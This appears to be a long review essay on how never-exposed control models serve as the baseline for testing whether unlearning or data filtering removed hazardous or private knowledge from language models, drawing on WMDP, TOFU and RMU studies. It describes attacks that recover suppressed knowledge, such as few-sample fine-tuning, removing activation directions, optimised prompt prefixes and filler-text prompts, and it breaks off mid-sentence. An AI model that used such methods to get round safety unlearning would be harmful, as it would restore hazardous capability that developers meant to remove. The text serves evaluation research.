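# Never-exposed control models as the false-positive floor for tests of absent knowledge

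## What a control model that never saw the data measures

A never-exposed control is a language model that researchers train in the same way as another model, but without one body of text. A developer may want a model to lack knowledge of some subject, such as techniques for altering dangerous viruses or the life of a private person who has asked for their information to be deleted. The developer can filter the relevant documents out before training or alter the finished model with a procedure called unlearning. Either way, someone then has to test whether the knowledge is missing, and the control serves as a point of comparison.

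Suppose the check uses four-option multiple-choice questions on the hazardous subject, and the model answers 48% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. That score alone doesn't show that the procedure failed and left a good part of the knowledge in place. A model that never saw the hazardous material might also do better than guessing, because some wrong options are easy to rule out or because ordinary biology is enough to answer some questions. If such a model gets 40%, most of the first model's margin over guessing has nothing to do with the hazardous documents, but if it gets 26%, nearly all of the margin probably comes from them.

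### The models and the tests

The forget set is the data whose effect should be absent, and the retain set is all the other training data. A full model has trained on both. An unlearned model is a full model altered after training to remove or suppress what it learned from the forget set. The never-exposed control trains on the retain set alone. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls it the retain model; elsewhere it is called the retrained model or oracle. Exposure means training on the forget set, so an unlearned model still counts as exposed.

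Testers have three main ways to look for knowledge that a model does not readily show. One is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as the correct answer to a question, from the model's activations. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. A probe can detect information that never appears in the model's written answers.

In an elicitation attack, testers try to draw out hidden knowledge by prompting the model, altering its activations or fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Relearning is fine-tuning an unlearned model to see how fast the knowledge returns.

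Membership inference is an attempt to tell from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. It usually assumes that a model assigns higher probability to text it was trained on. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026), for example, takes 50 question-answer pairs about the forgotten concept and 50 about unrelated topics, and measures how well the unlearned model's probabilities for them separate the two groups.

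### Two benchmarks: WMDP and TOFU

Much of the evidence comes from two sets of questions. One is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced this set of four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. A public list of questions on hazardous knowledge would help an attacker, so the experts who wrote WMDP asked about precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge. The preprint has 4,157 questions and the published version has 3,668. Of those 3,668, *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026) counts 1,273 on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity.

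The tester counts whichever of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but that a high score does not prove a model is dangerous, since the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. They also checked the proxy against 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning.

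The unlearning method introduced with the WMDP benchmark lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 65.5% to 29.3%. A linear probe trained on the unlearned model with half of the questions did only slightly better than chance on the other half. Both results were judged against 25%, the score expected from random guessing. A never-exposed version of Zephyr would have been a better baseline, but none existed. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) point out in *OpenUnlearning* that work on WMDP starts from off-the-shelf models, which have already trained on whatever their makers collected. Getting a control would require training a comparable model from scratch without the hazardous text.

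*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), uses invented knowledge, so its control model can be made by fine-tuning, which takes far less computing than training a model from scratch. GPT-4 wrote 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors, based on attributes such as birthplace, year of birth, genre and the parents' professions. Because no earlier text mentions these authors, a model's exposure to them is known exactly. The full model is an ordinary language model fine-tuned on all 4,000 pairs. The control is the same starting model fine-tuned on all the pairs except those about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors.

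Even here the score without exposure is well above zero. One of TOFU's measures, ROUGE-L recall, is the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear, in the same order, in the model's answer. Before any training on TOFU, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 and the smaller Phi-1.5 scored 0.44. Training on TOFU raised these scores to 0.98 and 0.87. A model can match many of the words without knowing the fact being tested. The correct reply to one question is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", and a model that names romance instead still matches eight of the ten words. A proper control might score even higher, because it would have learned from the other authors in TOFU how the answers are phrased.

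Dorna and colleagues fine-tuned 30 models with the information in a TOFU forget set and 30 without it, then measured how well word-overlap scores separated the two groups. On a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation, the result was 0.79. In a random pair with one model from each group, the model without the knowledge scores higher about one time in five.

### The excess over the floor

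The score that a test gives on never-exposed controls is its false-positive floor. Write A(tested), A(control) and A(full) for the accuracy of the three models on the same test. Then:

excess over the floor = A(tested) − A(control)

recovered share = (A(tested) − A(control)) / (A(full) − A(control))

The excess is measured in percentage points. The recovered share is the excess divided by the number of points the forget set added to the full model's score. "The same test" means the same procedure throughout. If the tester trains a probe or fine-tunes the unlearned model before asking the questions, they must do the same with the other two models.

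The estimate of how much knowledge remains after unlearning depends on the baseline. In an invented example, guessing scores 25%, the control 40%, the unlearned model 48% and the full model 70%. Measured from chance, the unlearned model keeps 23 of the full model's 45 points, so 51% of the knowledge seems to remain. Measured from the control, it keeps 8 of 30 points, or 27%.

The invented control is close to a real one. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats. The filtered models scored 39.9% and 41.2% on the biology part of WMDP, against 52.8% for an unfiltered model. Measured from chance, the first filtered model would seem to hold 54% of what the unfiltered model knows, although the filter was meant to keep the subject out altogether. If the filter missed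 some documents, the true floor is a little lower. The recovered share is also sensitive to small errors. Only about 13 points separate this filtered model from the unfiltered one, so an error of two points in the tested model's score would move the share by about 15 percentage points. Where the full model and the control score nearly the same, the share means very little and the plain excess is safer.

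A common correction for guessing can't replace a never-exposed control, because it removes only what blind guessing contributes and leaves in everything else a model can use without exposure. *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* uses the formula (acc − c) / (1 − c), where acc is accuracy and c is one divided by the number of options. A guesser gets 0, a perfect model gets 1, and the invented unlearned model would get 0.31.

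The excess can also be negative. *UNO* (2025), a study of unlearning in image generators, ran the same relearning attack on each unlearned model and on a retrained control, then counted how often each generated images of the forgotten class. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, every unlearned model produced fewer such images than the control. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, every unlearned model produced more, and only that result suggests that something remained from the original training.

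The control sometimes reverses a test's conclusion. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested models that process images and text, including LLaVA, for suppressed knowledge. It looked for forgotten questions that a model got wrong in their original form but right in every variant. In one benchmark, unlearned LLaVA models did this on 13% of the questions, but the retrained model, which never saw the data, did it on 26%, so the 13% is not evidence of suppressed knowledge.

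A negative excess should not count as more thorough removal. Li and colleagues' unlearned Zephyr model scored 29.3%, well below O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. The models differ too much to subtract one score from the other, but the gap suggests that ignorance alone would not bring a model that close to 25% on these questions. Unlearning probably affected more than its target, and Li and colleagues did find that it also removed knowledge of introductory virology.

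### How a test scores above chance without exposure

Clues in the questions are the most ordinary reason a control model scores above chance. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) found that in many multiple-choice benchmarks, most models can beat random guessing from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. Some models in the first study did worse than random because features of the options pointed away from the right answer, so chance is not a reliable lower limit either.

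Probes have a different problem because they learn from labelled examples. Given enough examples, a probe can learn to solve the task from general features of the text, and its accuracy is then weak evidence of what the language model had stored. One remedy is to use selectivity, which is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on randomly assigned ones.

Elicitation attacks may supply the answer they are supposed to uncover. Fine-tuning examples can teach patterns that run through a whole benchmark, and a long optimised prompt can carry information of its own. Feng and colleagues therefore ask of every successful attack whether the model had failed to forget or the attack had taught it the answer. A control does not detect gains that come from repairing a damaged model, because the control was never damaged. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), one crude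 unlearning method damaged Zephyr-7B so badly that its accuracy on general questions fell to 26%. Relearning raised that to 55%, and accuracy on the forgotten subject rose by about 17 points as well. Much of that gain came from repairing the model, which only the scores on unrelated questions reveal.

A model can also answer correctly by generic inference, using general knowledge, reasoning or clues in the question, without exposure to the forget set. GPT-4 was instructed to fit each fictional TOFU author's name to the author's birthplace, gender and year of birth, so a model that was never trained on an author can still make a fair guess at the birthplace from the name. One WMDP question is about which viral vectors can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which any gene therapy course would cover. Membership inference has a related problem. Language models give high probability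 to predictable text whether or not they have seen it, so a test that compares forgotten pairs with pairs on other topics can succeed merely because one topic is easier to predict.

Such results are false positives only if the test is meant to show whether the forget set still affects the model. A security officer may instead want to know whether the model can give an attacker a dangerous answer. A model that can work out the answer from textbook biology can give it to an attacker even if it never trained on the original document. Part of the disagreement over controls comes from this difference in purpose, and the rest concerns their cost and what cheaper comparisons can show.

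One view is that any hazardous answer a tester can recover is evidence against the claim of removal. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), for instance, counts a return to nearly the original WMDP accuracy after fine-tuning as recovered knowledge, without comparing the result to a never-exposed model. A second view, which Maini and colleagues built into TOFU, is that a model trained without the data sets the standard, so only a difference from that model is evidence of failed unlearning. A third view is that control tasks and untrained networks can supply the false-positive floor without a second full training run. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) uses a similar check on a classifier, pairing each question with the options of a different one. A model that really reads the question should then score at chance.

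## The view that any recovered answer counts against removal

Some researchers who test unlearning for safety omit a never-exposed control because their standard doesn't require one. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) require that nobody be able to recover the unlearned information by fine-tuning, probing or any other strategy. On a four-option test, testers who adopt this standard need two reference points, the 25% expected from guessing and the model's score before unlearning. If an attack raises the unlearned model's score from near 25% to near its old level, they conclude that the knowledge was never removed.

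Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, limit which attacks count. They consider unlearning to have failed if at least one method recovers significant accuracy, either without changing the model's weights or by training it on data that has little or no mutual information with the target knowledge. Such data reveals almost nothing about that knowledge, so it cannot supply the answers. Without this limit, fine-tuning any model on a virology textbook would count as recovering virology knowledge, even if the model had never learned it.

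They also explain that matching a retrained model does not satisfy them, because a language model may answer just like one that never saw the data while its weights still hold knowledge that an adversary could retrieve. This is a good objection to comparing the two models' ordinary answers, but it does not apply when both models undergo the same attack.

### Recovery that looks too quick to be teaching

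Most of the evidence concerns Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, the method that Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP. RMU fine-tunes a few of the network's lower layers. When the model reads hazardous text, its activations at a chosen layer should move towards a fixed random vector. When it reads harmless text, they should stay where the original model had them. Training therefore minimises the average of

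‖a′ − c·u‖² on the forget set + α · ‖a′ − a‖² on the retain set

where a′ is the activation in the model under training, a is the activation in the original model, u is a random direction chosen once at the start, c sets how long the random vector is, and α sets how much weight the harmless text gets.

This formula does not require the model to lose any particular fact. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, describe a network that fills with "junk" when a hazardous topic comes up. They asked Zephyr-7B how a feature of ARM processors affects the development of software exploits. The original model gave a sensible answer, but the RMU version produced broken phrases and blank lines. A model in that state would score near 25% even if every fact were still in its weights.

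Łucki and colleagues attacked the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B and two versions they trained themselves. One used negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method that trains the model away from given answers. The other used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of safety training, to teach the model to refuse hazardous questions. The table gives accuracy on the 1,273 WMDP biology questions, on which the original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4%.

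| Attack by Łucki and colleagues | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set samples (best result) | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set samples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing one activation direction per layer | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting a small set of weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
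| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |

Fine-tuning on five scientific abstracts from the forget set gave the RMU model about 410 more correct answers. Five abstracts seem unlikely to have taught it that many. The retain-set result is stronger evidence, because ten general-biology documents that do not overlap with the forget set restored nearly as much. Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark covering 57 subjects, fell by less than two points. With 1,000 retain-set samples, all three models recovered fully. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that a small, loosely related set of texts, such as public medical articles, can reverse unlearning.

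Removing an activation direction leaves the weights unchanged and adds no text to the prompt, so it is hard to call it teaching. It is less clear that the optimised prefix teaches nothing, because an automated search tuned it on six WMDP questions, and Feng and colleagues report that some unlearning evaluations put substantial new information into the model.

For RMU, the missing control hardly matters. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models score about 40%, and always picking the longest option scores 46%. A never-exposed Zephyr might do somewhat better than the filtered models, or even better than 46%, but it would have to reach about 60% to account for the recovered score.

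The NPO results are harder to interpret without a never-exposed control. Deleting weights raised the NPO model's score from 29.5% to 40.4%. That is 15 points above chance, which could be hidden knowledge, but it is also about what the filtered models scored with no attack. The gain might therefore be only the return of ordinary biology that NPO had suppressed along with its target. The fine-tuning results are complicated by a difference in training format. For NPO and DPO, Łucki and colleagues turned the fine-tuning documents into multiple-choice questions, so those attacks also gave the models practice in the test's format. They fine-tuned the RMU model on plain text. They see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO, although it also did more damage to the model's general ability.

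### Removing one direction from the activations

The most direct evidence that RMU hides knowledge comes from undoing its mechanism. If unlearning works by adding one large vector to the activations, an attacker can estimate that vector and remove it. Arditi and Chughtai ran hazardous prompts through the original and the unlearned Zephyr, averaged the difference in activations, and stopped the unlearned model from writing in that direction. This closed about 71% of the gap between the two models on the WMDP biology questions and about 45% on the cybersecurity questions.

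The repaired model wrote fluently again but did not always answer correctly. When asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a common antiviral, the original Zephyr named one, while the repaired model answered that none was known. Arditi and Chughtai inferred that RMU also has a deeper effect that remains after the junk is removed.

Some of that deeper effect disappeared when Łucki and colleagues estimated a separate direction for every layer. Accuracy reached 64.7%, slightly above the original model's score, compared with 54.2% for the single direction. A tester who stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that RMU had removed knowledge that a modest change to the attack recovered. Both versions rely on the original model, which an outside attacker may not have. Without it, accuracy was between 52.5% and 54.6%, and general ability fell by a few points.

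A 2026 replication tested the single-direction attack on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology questions. The attack raised the RMU version's score from 28.0% to 53.9%, closing 57% of its gap to the original. An NPO version recovered 64% of its gap but wrote incoherent text whatever the question, so its higher score is weak evidence of usable knowledge. Two of the six versions showed no confirmed recovery.

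The replication also removed random directions and a matched direction constructed in the same way as the real one, and neither produced a significant gain. The gain from removing the real direction therefore depends on the specific vector that unlearning introduced, and not just on disturbing the activations or on the procedure for constructing a direction.

All of these comparisons use a model that trained on the hazardous text, so they don't show what a model without that training would score. To measure that, a tester would have to apply RMU to a never-exposed model, remove the resulting direction in the same way, and ask the same questions. If that model's score also rose from 28% to about 50%, most of the recovered answers would be general biology that RMU had suppressed along with the hazardous knowledge.

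The replication's other experiment better supports the claim that the knowledge survived. Fine-tuning the RMU version on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no information about pathogens, raised its biology score from 28.1% to 69.5%, while its MMLU score fell by about three points. The same fine-tuning raised the biology score of a version unlearned by another method, GradDiff, from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%, so repairing a broken model could account for much of that gain.

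A correct letter also overstates how much knowledge the attack recovered. In small samples of written answers after the direction attack, the model's reasoning supported only 40% to 47% of the newly correct choices. It supported only 60% to 63% of the choices on questions that the same models had answered correctly all along, so part of the problem lies in the damaged models rather than the attack.

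### What prompts and probes miss

An unlearned model can pass many tests and still fail another. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on rephrased WMDP biology questions. They rewrote the questions as dialogues and poems, removed technical terms, translated the questions into other languages and put unrelated filler text in front of them. They also trained linear probes on each layer to predict the correct answer.

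One method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), clearly failed. An ELM version of Zephyr scored about 30% on the original questions and 57.3% when a passage of meaningless Hindi came first, against 66.5% for the original model. Probes likewise found the answers in the activations once the Hindi text was present. The filler contains no biology, so it can't have supplied the answers. Jang and colleagues tried many prompts, and picking the best score always inflates it a little, but luck does not produce a gain of 27 points over more than a thousand questions. The trick also worked on ELM versions of Mistral and Llama 3.

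RMU's accuracy stayed between 26% and 34% under every rephrasing, and the probes found nothing useful, so Jang and colleagues count RMU among the methods with robust knowledge removal. But Łucki and colleagues brought the same public RMU model back to 62.4% accuracy with five abstracts. Li and colleagues' own probe had also found almost nothing. Probes read the network's activations for a given question, and RMU scrambles those activations. The facts may remain in weights that the scrambled activations never properly use.

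The strict standard has a strong practical justification. Failed attacks are weak evidence that knowledge is gone, because an untried attack might still recover it. One successful attack can be enough to show that the knowledge remains, provided that a model without it could not have produced the same result.

That proviso affects one of Jang and colleagues' own inferences. The RMU model gave a valid letter on only about 40% of the questions, and about 40% of those answers were correct. They take this as support for the idea that unlearning suppresses answers at the output and leaves the knowledge in the model. But the filtered models also scored roughly 40% on the whole biology set, so the RMU model's score is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the questions the RMU model answered may be easier or harder than the rest.

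### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, try to choose questions whose answers the retraining itself can't teach. They point out that relearning tests lack a reliable baseline, so when accuracy returns after some number of training steps, nobody can say whether that number is small enough to prove that the knowledge was hidden.

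Their definition of removal is exact. Take the question whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the model's weights should not be predictably different in a world where the answer was 1949. Formally, let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the information only if

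I(U(θ); Y) = 0

which means that the unlearned weights carry no information about the answer. Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to questions that are practically impossible to guess. Anyone can rule out a founding date a million years ago without having learned the real one.

Researchers cannot calculate this quantity for a large network, so they estimate it with an attack. The developer unlearns a collection of independent facts, and the tester splits the collection at random into a training part, T, and a held-out part, V. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on T, and the tester scores it on V. Because the facts are independent, learning T should not help the model guess V, so the attacker can train much harder than in an ordinary relearning test. But if unlearning only taught the model to withhold this kind of answer, fine-tuning on T should also make it less likely to withhold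 the answers in V.

Deeb and Roger built four question sets and ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B:

- **Years** asks when events of the twentieth century took place.
- **MMLU** uses groups of subjects with little overlap, so that the attacker trains on some groups and the tester uses another.
- **WMDP-Deduped** keeps 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions in WMDP, after aggressive filtering to remove near-duplicates and questions that test a skill.
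- **Random Birthdays** pairs invented names with random years of birth, which the model has to learn by fine-tuning before anyone can unlearn them.

In each test, the attacker trained the model on 628 questions and the tester scored it on 157 others. The unlearning used prose statements of the facts, while the attack and the test used multiple choice, so a method could not succeed merely by suppressing one question format.

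They unlearned the facts with RMU, with gradient difference, which raises the model's error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, and with training on wrong answers. They then computed a recovery rate:

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after the attack / accuracy on V of the original model after the same attack

For facts learned in the original pretraining, every method that kept general ability largely intact had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Stronger unlearning helped little. On the Years set, even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on the retain questions to 25%, the attack still recovered most of the forgotten dates.

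The 88% recovery rate is a ratio of raw accuracies, with no correction for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 70% after the attack, so the unlearned model scores about 62%. A model that knew nothing and guessed would score 25% and still get a recovery rate of 36%. Measured from guessing, the unlearned model has recovered 81% of the original's margin. If a never-exposed control would have scored 40% after the same attack, the share measured from the control's score is 72%. Most of the knowledge survived by any of these measures, but the estimated amount depends on the baseline, which the raw ratio does not subtract.

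Deeb and Roger ran one never-exposed baseline, applying the attack to a model that had never trained on Random Birthdays. The highest accuracy was 31.2%, six points above guessing, on facts that nobody can infer. Trying several training settings and keeping the best result would be enough to produce a margin this small.

This baseline changes the interpretation of one of Deeb and Roger's results. On Random Birthdays, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Since the original model can't have scored above 100%, the unlearned models must have scored below 35%. That is up to ten points above guessing but less than four points above the never-exposed model, which is within the uncertainty of about 5.5 points that Deeb and Roger calculate for their scores. Those two methods may well have removed the birthdays. RMU did not, since its recovery rate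 on the same set was high. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more shallowly than facts from pretraining and are easier to erase. If so, tests on invented facts would overstate how well unlearning methods work.

They also checked that the attack can find knowledge that is certainly present. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on the random birthdays until it reached 98% accuracy, then ran the unlearning on only the second half, which left the facts intact in the first. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%. Because accuracy after the attack is 31% when the knowledge was never there and 83% when it is hidden, the test can tell the two cases apart, at least for facts of this kind.

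Deeb and Roger report no such baseline for the other three sets. It would have been harder to obtain, because it needs a model whose pretraining left those facts out. Their split rules out the simplest form of teaching, in which the attacker trains the model on the answers that the tester will ask for. But the model can still infer an answer in V from other things it knows. One of their questions offers 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978 as the year when Juan Carlos became King of Spain. A model that has never read the date of his accession can get it right if it knows that Franco died in 1975 and that Juan Carlos succeeded him. The 628 practice questions can also teach habits that apply across a whole benchmark, such as favouring the longest option. Random birth years have no such patterns, so the 31.2% baseline can't be used as the floor on WMDP.

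The design can also miss knowledge. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not recover V, and the model would pass with its knowledge intact. Deeb and Roger say that passing their test does not guarantee removal. The test also needs sets of independent facts, so it doesn't cover broad abilities such as writing code.

### When the source of an answer does not matter

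Another, more practical argument for ignoring never-exposed controls is that an attacker can use an inferred answer as readily as a remembered one. A never-exposed model that gives a dangerous answer is therefore unsafe too. Subtracting its score from the tested model's would hide part of the danger from someone deciding whether to release the tested model, who needs to know everything it can do. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, for instance, could still use hazardous text that a user placed in the prompt.

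This argument is right about release decisions, but it does not make 25% the correct baseline for them. An attacker who asks an open question gets no list of options, so points that a model earns by picking the longest option do not add to the danger. An answer that the attacker first had to put into the fine-tuning data does not add to it either. Only answers that the model can produce in realistic use should count, and a multiple-choice score measures those only roughly. Deeb and Roger concede a related point, that safety may require only that the information be hard enough to get, which is less than full removal.

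The harm argument also has no bearing on whether removal worked. A model that fails a safety test might have retained the forget set, or it might have reached the same answers without it, and the two cases need different remedies. If the model scores far above a never-exposed control, a better unlearning method could help. If it scores about the same, unlearning the same documents more thoroughly will mostly just damage the model. The developer would have to remove a wider body of knowledge, which would make the model less useful for legitimate biology, or restrict who can use it. When a private person has asked a company to delete their data, only the source of an answer matters, because a correct guess is no evidence that the company kept the record.

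An audit method needs the comparison even more. Suppose an attack "recovers" hazardous knowledge from nine in ten models that retained it and also from nine in ten that never had it. Each positive result may correctly show that the model can answer dangerous questions, but the attack is worthless as a test for retained knowledge, because a positive result doesn't change the odds of retention. Łucki and colleagues' results on RMU do not have this problem, since a never-exposed Zephyr would not plausibly score in the sixties. But a recovery that stops at 40% or 45% can't be interpreted until someone has run the same attack on a never-exposed model.

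## The view that a model trained without the data sets the standard

When someone asks a company to delete their records, the company could discard its language model and train a new one on the remaining data. Researchers call this exact unlearning. The new model would hold nothing from the deleted records, so many researchers treat it as the standard that methods needing less computation have to match.

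Maini and colleagues trace the formal version of this standard to two papers from 2021, by Bourtoule and colleagues and by Sekhari and colleagues. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so the same data can produce many different models. The formal condition therefore compares probabilities. In its usual form, for any collection S of possible models,

P(unlearned model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model in S) + δ

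and the same inequality must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning and retraining produce every model with the same probability, and no test could do better than guess which procedure made a given model. That covers prompts, probes and fine-tuning attacks all at once, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

A tester can't check this condition on a finished language model, because estimating the probabilities takes many copies of both the unlearned model and the control. Maini and colleagues note that the guidelines for a 2023 unlearning competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, involved more than 500 copies, too many to be practical for large language models. They also cite a 2022 result by Thudi and colleagues that in some settings no audit can establish unlearning, even with a full record of the training. TOFU therefore tests one consequence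 of the condition, that the unlearned model and the control should answer questions about the forget set similarly.

### Truth ratios and forget quality

TOFU makes this comparison with the truth ratio, which records how probable a model finds false answers relative to the true one. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the correct answer and five false answers in a similar form. For the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the paraphrase gives her primary literary genre as historical fiction, and a false answer puts romance in its place. Then

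truth ratio = average over the false answers of P(false answer | question)^(1/length) / P(paraphrased true answer | question)^(1/length)

where length is the number of tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and writes. The exponent keeps long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. A ratio well below 1 means that the model favours the truth, a ratio near 1 means that it has no preference, and a ratio above 1 means that it favours the false answers. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning raises the probability of the exact wording in the training data, whatever else the model has learned.

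A never-exposed control will not score exactly 1 on every question, since some false answers are less plausible than others. Its floor is a distribution of truth ratios, one for each question in the forget set. The tester computes the same ratios for the unlearned model and compares the two distributions with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest vertical gap between their cumulative curves. The test returns a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues call this p-value the forget quality. When it is high, the test doesn't detect a difference between the unlearned model and the control.

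They rejected comparing the raw probability of the correct answer, because two controls that differ only in random seed can assign it different probabilities. They also rejected tests that compare averages or medians, which can miss other differences between two distributions.

The measure responds to exposure. Comparing a control with a full model, both versions of Llama-2-7B, gave a p-value of about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 400 questions about 20 forgotten authors. In the other direction, comparing Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5 models trained on the same retained authors gave a p-value of 0.90 on questions about those authors. This check is less informative about the floor because both models had trained on the questions. Comparing two controls on authors that neither had seen would be more relevant.

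A p-value also depends on how many questions the tester asks. By the usual approximation for this test, a p-value of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹ on 400 questions corresponds to a largest gap of about 0.33 between the curves. On the 40 questions in TOFU's smallest forget set, the same gap would give a p-value of about 0.03, and a gap of 0.30 would give one just above the customary 0.05 threshold. On 400 questions, the gap has to be below 0.10 for the p-value to exceed 0.05. A high forget quality on a small forget set is therefore weak evidence that the models match.

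This makes the failures on the smallest set more informative. Maini and colleagues tried four simple unlearning methods, and none raised forget quality above 0.05 when removing two authors, even after ten passes through the data. With ten authors to forget, several unlearned models reached a high forget quality, but their general ability fell sharply. One version of Llama-2-7B answered a question about an author's future plans by repeating the word "running". TOFU reports general ability alongside forget quality because a badly damaged model can resemble the control on one statistic.

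### Testing the measures on 60 models with known histories

Dorna and colleagues used their pools of 30 models with the information in the forget set and 30 without it to find out which measures respond to that knowledge. The forget set was the 400 questions about 20 TOFU authors, and all 60 models started from Llama-3.2-1B.

They varied the training so that a measure could not succeed by detecting an incidental feature of the format. Ten of the exposed models trained on the original question-answer pairs, ten on a version with the forget-set answers reworded, and ten on a version that turned those answers into biographies. Ten of the unexposed models trained on the retain set alone, ten on the retain set plus the forget-set questions with wrong answers, and ten on the retain set plus celebrity biographies. Each group of ten combined five learning rates, which set the size of the training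 steps, with two stopping points.

For each measure, they scored all 60 models and calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the share of pairs, made up of one model from each pool, in which the exposed model scores higher, with ties counting as half. There are 900 such pairs, so the AUC of 0.79 for ROUGE-L, TOFU's word-overlap score, means that the exposed model scored higher in about 711 of them.

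In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) later applied the same measures to pools of the same size. The table gives both sets of results.

| Measure | What it records | AUC, Dorna and colleagues | AUC, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth ratio | Preference for the true answer over a false one | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Min-K membership test | Probability of the least expected tokens | 0.93 | 0.91 |
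| Extraction strength | How little of the answer the model needs before it completes the rest exactly | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Exact memorisation | Share of answer tokens that are the model's top prediction | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Probability | Probability of the original answer | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ROUGE-L | Word overlap with the correct answer | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Paraphrased probability | Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.71 |

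The other membership tests in the first study scored between 0.81 and 0.93. For this exercise, Dorna and colleagues reversed the truth ratio, dividing the probability of the true answer by the sum of the probabilities of the true and false answers. Higher values mean more knowledge, and a model with no preference scores 0.5.

The truth ratio outperforms the other measures in both studies, but the score for exact memorisation fell by 0.08 from one study to the other, so a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 between measures means little. The composition of the unexposed pool also affects the scores. The ten models trained on wrong answers had learned to favour false statements about these authors, which probably makes them easier for the truth ratio to identify. The same training probably has the opposite effect for ROUGE-L, because the wrong answers share much of their wording with the right ones.

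None of the 60 models had gone through unlearning. A high AUC therefore shows that a measure can distinguish models that learned the facts from models that were never trained on them, but it is weaker evidence that the measure can detect knowledge hidden by an unlearning procedure.

### Comparing an unlearned model's recovery with a control's

Dorna and colleagues address hidden knowledge with a relearning test that includes a control. They fine-tune an unlearned model on the full forget set for one epoch, which is one pass through the data, and do the same to a never-exposed model. Since this teaches the answers directly, both models improve. The control's gain estimates how much one pass teaches a model that starts from ignorance. For any measure m,

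r = (m before − m after, for the control) / (m before − m after, for the unlearned model)

R = min(r, 1)

Suppose fine-tuning raises a control's ROUGE-L score from 0.40 to 0.60 and an unlearned model's from 0.40 to 0.80. The ratio of their gains is 0.20 / 0.40, or 0.5. Both models started with the same score, but the unlearned model gained twice as much from the same fine-tuning, so it probably retained some knowledge that its initial ROUGE-L score didn't detect.

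R grades the measure, using the unlearned models as test cases. Dorna and colleagues built roughly 400 of these models with eight methods, then excluded any that had lost more than 20% of their general ability or that the measure did not count as unlearned. ROUGE-L scored 0.48, the truth ratio 0.43, the membership tests between 0.40 and 0.59, and extraction strength 0.68. The truth ratio was best at separating the two pools but among the worst at predicting what a model would relearn.

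The control still can't detect gains that come from repairing a damaged model. Excluding the most damaged models limits this problem without removing it.

Lee and colleagues object to the cap at 1, which gives full marks when the unlearned model relearns more slowly than the control. They replace the ratio with

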